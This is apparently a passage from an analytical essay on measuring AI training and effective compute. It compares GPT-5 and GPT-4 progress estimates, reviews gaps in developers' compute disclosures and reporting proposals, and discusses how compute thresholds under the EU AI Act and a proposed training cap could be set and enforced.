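| OpenAI's prediction losses | 1.5× to 8× | The base model's ability to predict OpenAI's code |
| Progress of 3× a year | About 35× | Training compute multiplied by an older trend in pretraining methods |
| Progress of 6× a year | About 185× | Training compute multiplied by a trend in benchmark scores |

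The figure of 35 times is a projection. It assumes that OpenAI's pretraining methods kept improving at the pace researchers found in models from 2012 to 2023, and that all of the improvement went into better prediction. The calculation also applies a rate for pretraining to a total that includes RL. Using only the estimated pretraining compute gives a figure of 11 to 30 times.

That is still more than the 1.5 to 8 times implied by the losses, which come from OpenAI's own models. The losses are the better evidence for the narrower question of how much the base model improved at prediction, despite the assumptions in the conversion.

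The 185-fold estimate applies to the finished model, because the rate of 6 times a year comes from benchmark scores that recent models achieved with RL and long reasoning. It therefore approximates how much compute the methods of early 2023 would have needed to match GPT-5's results on such tests. It still assumes that OpenAI's methods improved at the average rate for the best models. Converting the two models' own scores instead gave about 500-fold, which would mean methods improved about ninefold a year.

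Multiplying the 185 by another ten for reasoning, to get 1,850, would count reasoning twice, because the benchmark scores used to estimate the 6 already include its benefit. Adding a separate amount for RL compute would also be double counting, since the 2.5 already includes that compute and those scores include its benefits.

Applying the factor of ten to the loss-based range of 15 to 80 times doesn't double-count any gains, because the losses include neither RL nor reasoning. But the factor comes from early reasoning models that, according to Epoch AI, most likely used less than 20% more training compute than their ordinary counterparts. GPT-5's RL might have used anywhere from 10% to 200% as much compute as its pretraining, so the factor could be quite wrong for GPT-5.

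The ranges are wide even if the estimate of training compute is right. With the full interval for pretraining progress, the 35 becomes a range of 10 to 210. For the benchmark method, the central rates from the three Llama families ran from 4 to 20 times a year, so the 185 becomes a range of 70 to 3,300. The base model seems to have improved modestly, and the finished model seems to have improved far more on benchmark-like tasks, though the exact multiple for the finished model is mostly guesswork.

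None of these figures is much use to a customer, who would need both models' scores on their own kind of task at several levels of spending.

### Who can fill in the entries

Outsiders can do a good deal of the work for models with published weights, but much less for closed models such as GPT-5.

| Entry | Closed models | Models with published weights |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining compute | Rough outside estimates | Outsiders can calculate it if they know the number of training tokens |
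| RL compute and its parts | Only the developer | Usually only the developer |
| Compute for synthetic data | Only the developer | Usually only the developer |
| Base-model loss on common text | Only the developer | Anyone, if the developer released the base model |
| Score against inference price | Anyone with access | Anyone with suitable hardware or access |
| Inference FLOP per task | Only the developer | Anyone who counts the tokens |

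Published weights don't guarantee good records, though. *What Carries Forward?* (Islam and Zaman, 2026) checked the documentation of 41 open-weight and open-source releases against 24 criteria for pretraining disclosure. Only two releases met the criterion for compute used in the final training run. But 37 met the criterion for data size, which an outsider can often multiply by the parameter count to estimate pretraining compute. The audit did not cover RL.

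Newer releases don't reliably report more about compute. Islam and Zaman compared successive models in ten families and found that developers started meeting a compute criterion in six cases and stopped in ten. DeepSeek's overall score fell from 6 out of 24 to 3. Even OLMo 3, which is fully open, didn't get the credit its predecessor had received for reporting final training compute.

*The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (2026), one of several current proposals for better reporting, urges developers to report post-training costs by stage. In the project it studied, RL took about 1.4 million GPU-hours, or 17% of the total, excluding the generation of training data. Because of exclusions like this, each entry needs a label stating what it covers.

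Cunningham and colleagues list data that companies could publish without revealing too much, including training compute for models since 2024, post-training compute, and algorithmic efficiency measured at several scales. Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI wants developers to share their prediction losses. This would fill the entry for base models, but he acknowledges that a shared test still needs a way to compare developers who use different data.

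The European Union's guidelines for its AI Act are already changing what some developers report. *Thomson* (2026), the technical report on a family of language models, estimates the compute of each training stage from the chips used and the running time, as the guidelines suggest. Every RL stage also used 32 Nvidia B200 chips to run models that judged the answers, and the report counts those chips separately. A developer's own figures can also be partly estimates, since the report's figures for the large model use utilisation measured while training the small one.

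The proposals differ on which compute to count. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) recommends counting all the compute a project used. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, proposes counting by default only computation that contributes directly to updating the released model's parameters. The first total is better for estimating a model's development cost, while the second is closer to the compute in a scaling law. With separate entries, a developer could report both totals.

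### Is a single figure worth having?

There is a strong case against reducing a model to one effective-compute figure. The figure depends on the test, the reference method and the token budget, and for RL there may be no finite equivalent. Some figures also imply training runs that no developer could have carried out. Epoch AI points out that there currently isn't enough pretraining data for a run many orders of magnitude larger than Grok 4's, so a figure that large is an extrapolation.

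*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* suggests measuring progress along several axes, including efficiency, stability, capability and the cost of deployment. This seems clearly better than a single number for describing how GPT-5 differs from GPT-4. Saying that the base model improved by up to 8 times and the finished model by perhaps 185 times is more informative than giving any average of the two.

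Forecasters find it harder to do without a single figure. Cunningham and colleagues model how AI could speed up its own development, and their equations require one rate of progress in methods. They ask when progress would keep accelerating without any growth in human labour or compute. For that to happen with methods improving threefold a year, each additional point on the Epoch Capabilities Index would have to raise research productivity by at least 15%. They roughly estimate the actual effect at 9%, which is too low.

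They also cite an estimate that methods improve tenfold a year when post-training is included. If that rate replaces the threefold one and everything else stays the same, the required effect falls to about 7%, and the condition is met. This is only weak evidence that such an acceleration has begun, because the other inputs are just as uncertain. But a forecaster who uses a rate of algorithmic progress without saying whether it includes post-training could reach either conclusion.

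Regulators have to know before a model's release whether extra rules apply, but effective compute is hard to measure until the finished model has been tested. Erben and colleagues therefore defend thresholds based on ordinary training compute. Developers can estimate it in advance, outsiders can potentially verify it, and it roughly tracks the resources that went into a model. The Frontier Model Forum's *Measuring Training Compute* takes a similar position on behalf of major AI companies. It describes training compute as a useful proxy until measures of capability mature, and as one possible trigger for closer testing.

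Both acknowledge that it is only a proxy, and it has become a worse one. When the EU drafted the AI Act, pretraining made up 90–99% of training compute, according to Epoch AI. Now a small amount of later training can change a model considerably. Under the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a company that modifies another developer's model takes on a provider's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. DeepSeek used less than 4% of the original compute to turn a base model into R1-Zero, so a company could add reasoning to another developer's model and stay far below the limit.

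Effective compute can still help regulators decide when to change a threshold. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) considers an international agreement that would ban training runs above a certain size. As methods improve, governments would have to lower the limit to keep the same capabilities out of reach. He cites estimates that methods improve by a factor of 3 to 60 a year. A limit that starts at 1e25 FLOP would have to fall to about 1.1e24 after two years at the lower rate and 2.8e21 at the higher one. Eight H100 chips could complete a training run of 2.8e21 FLOP in about ten days, so whether governments could enforce the agreement by monitoring only large data centres depends on the rate.

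Erben and colleagues suggest avoiding this calculation by using compute thresholds to identify the 10 to 20 most advanced models, whatever those models can do, and adjusting the thresholds as training runs grow. Regulators would then only need to rank models by training compute, not estimate algorithmic progress. The drawback is that the rules would stop covering a dangerous capability once smaller developers could reach it with less compute than the leaders use.
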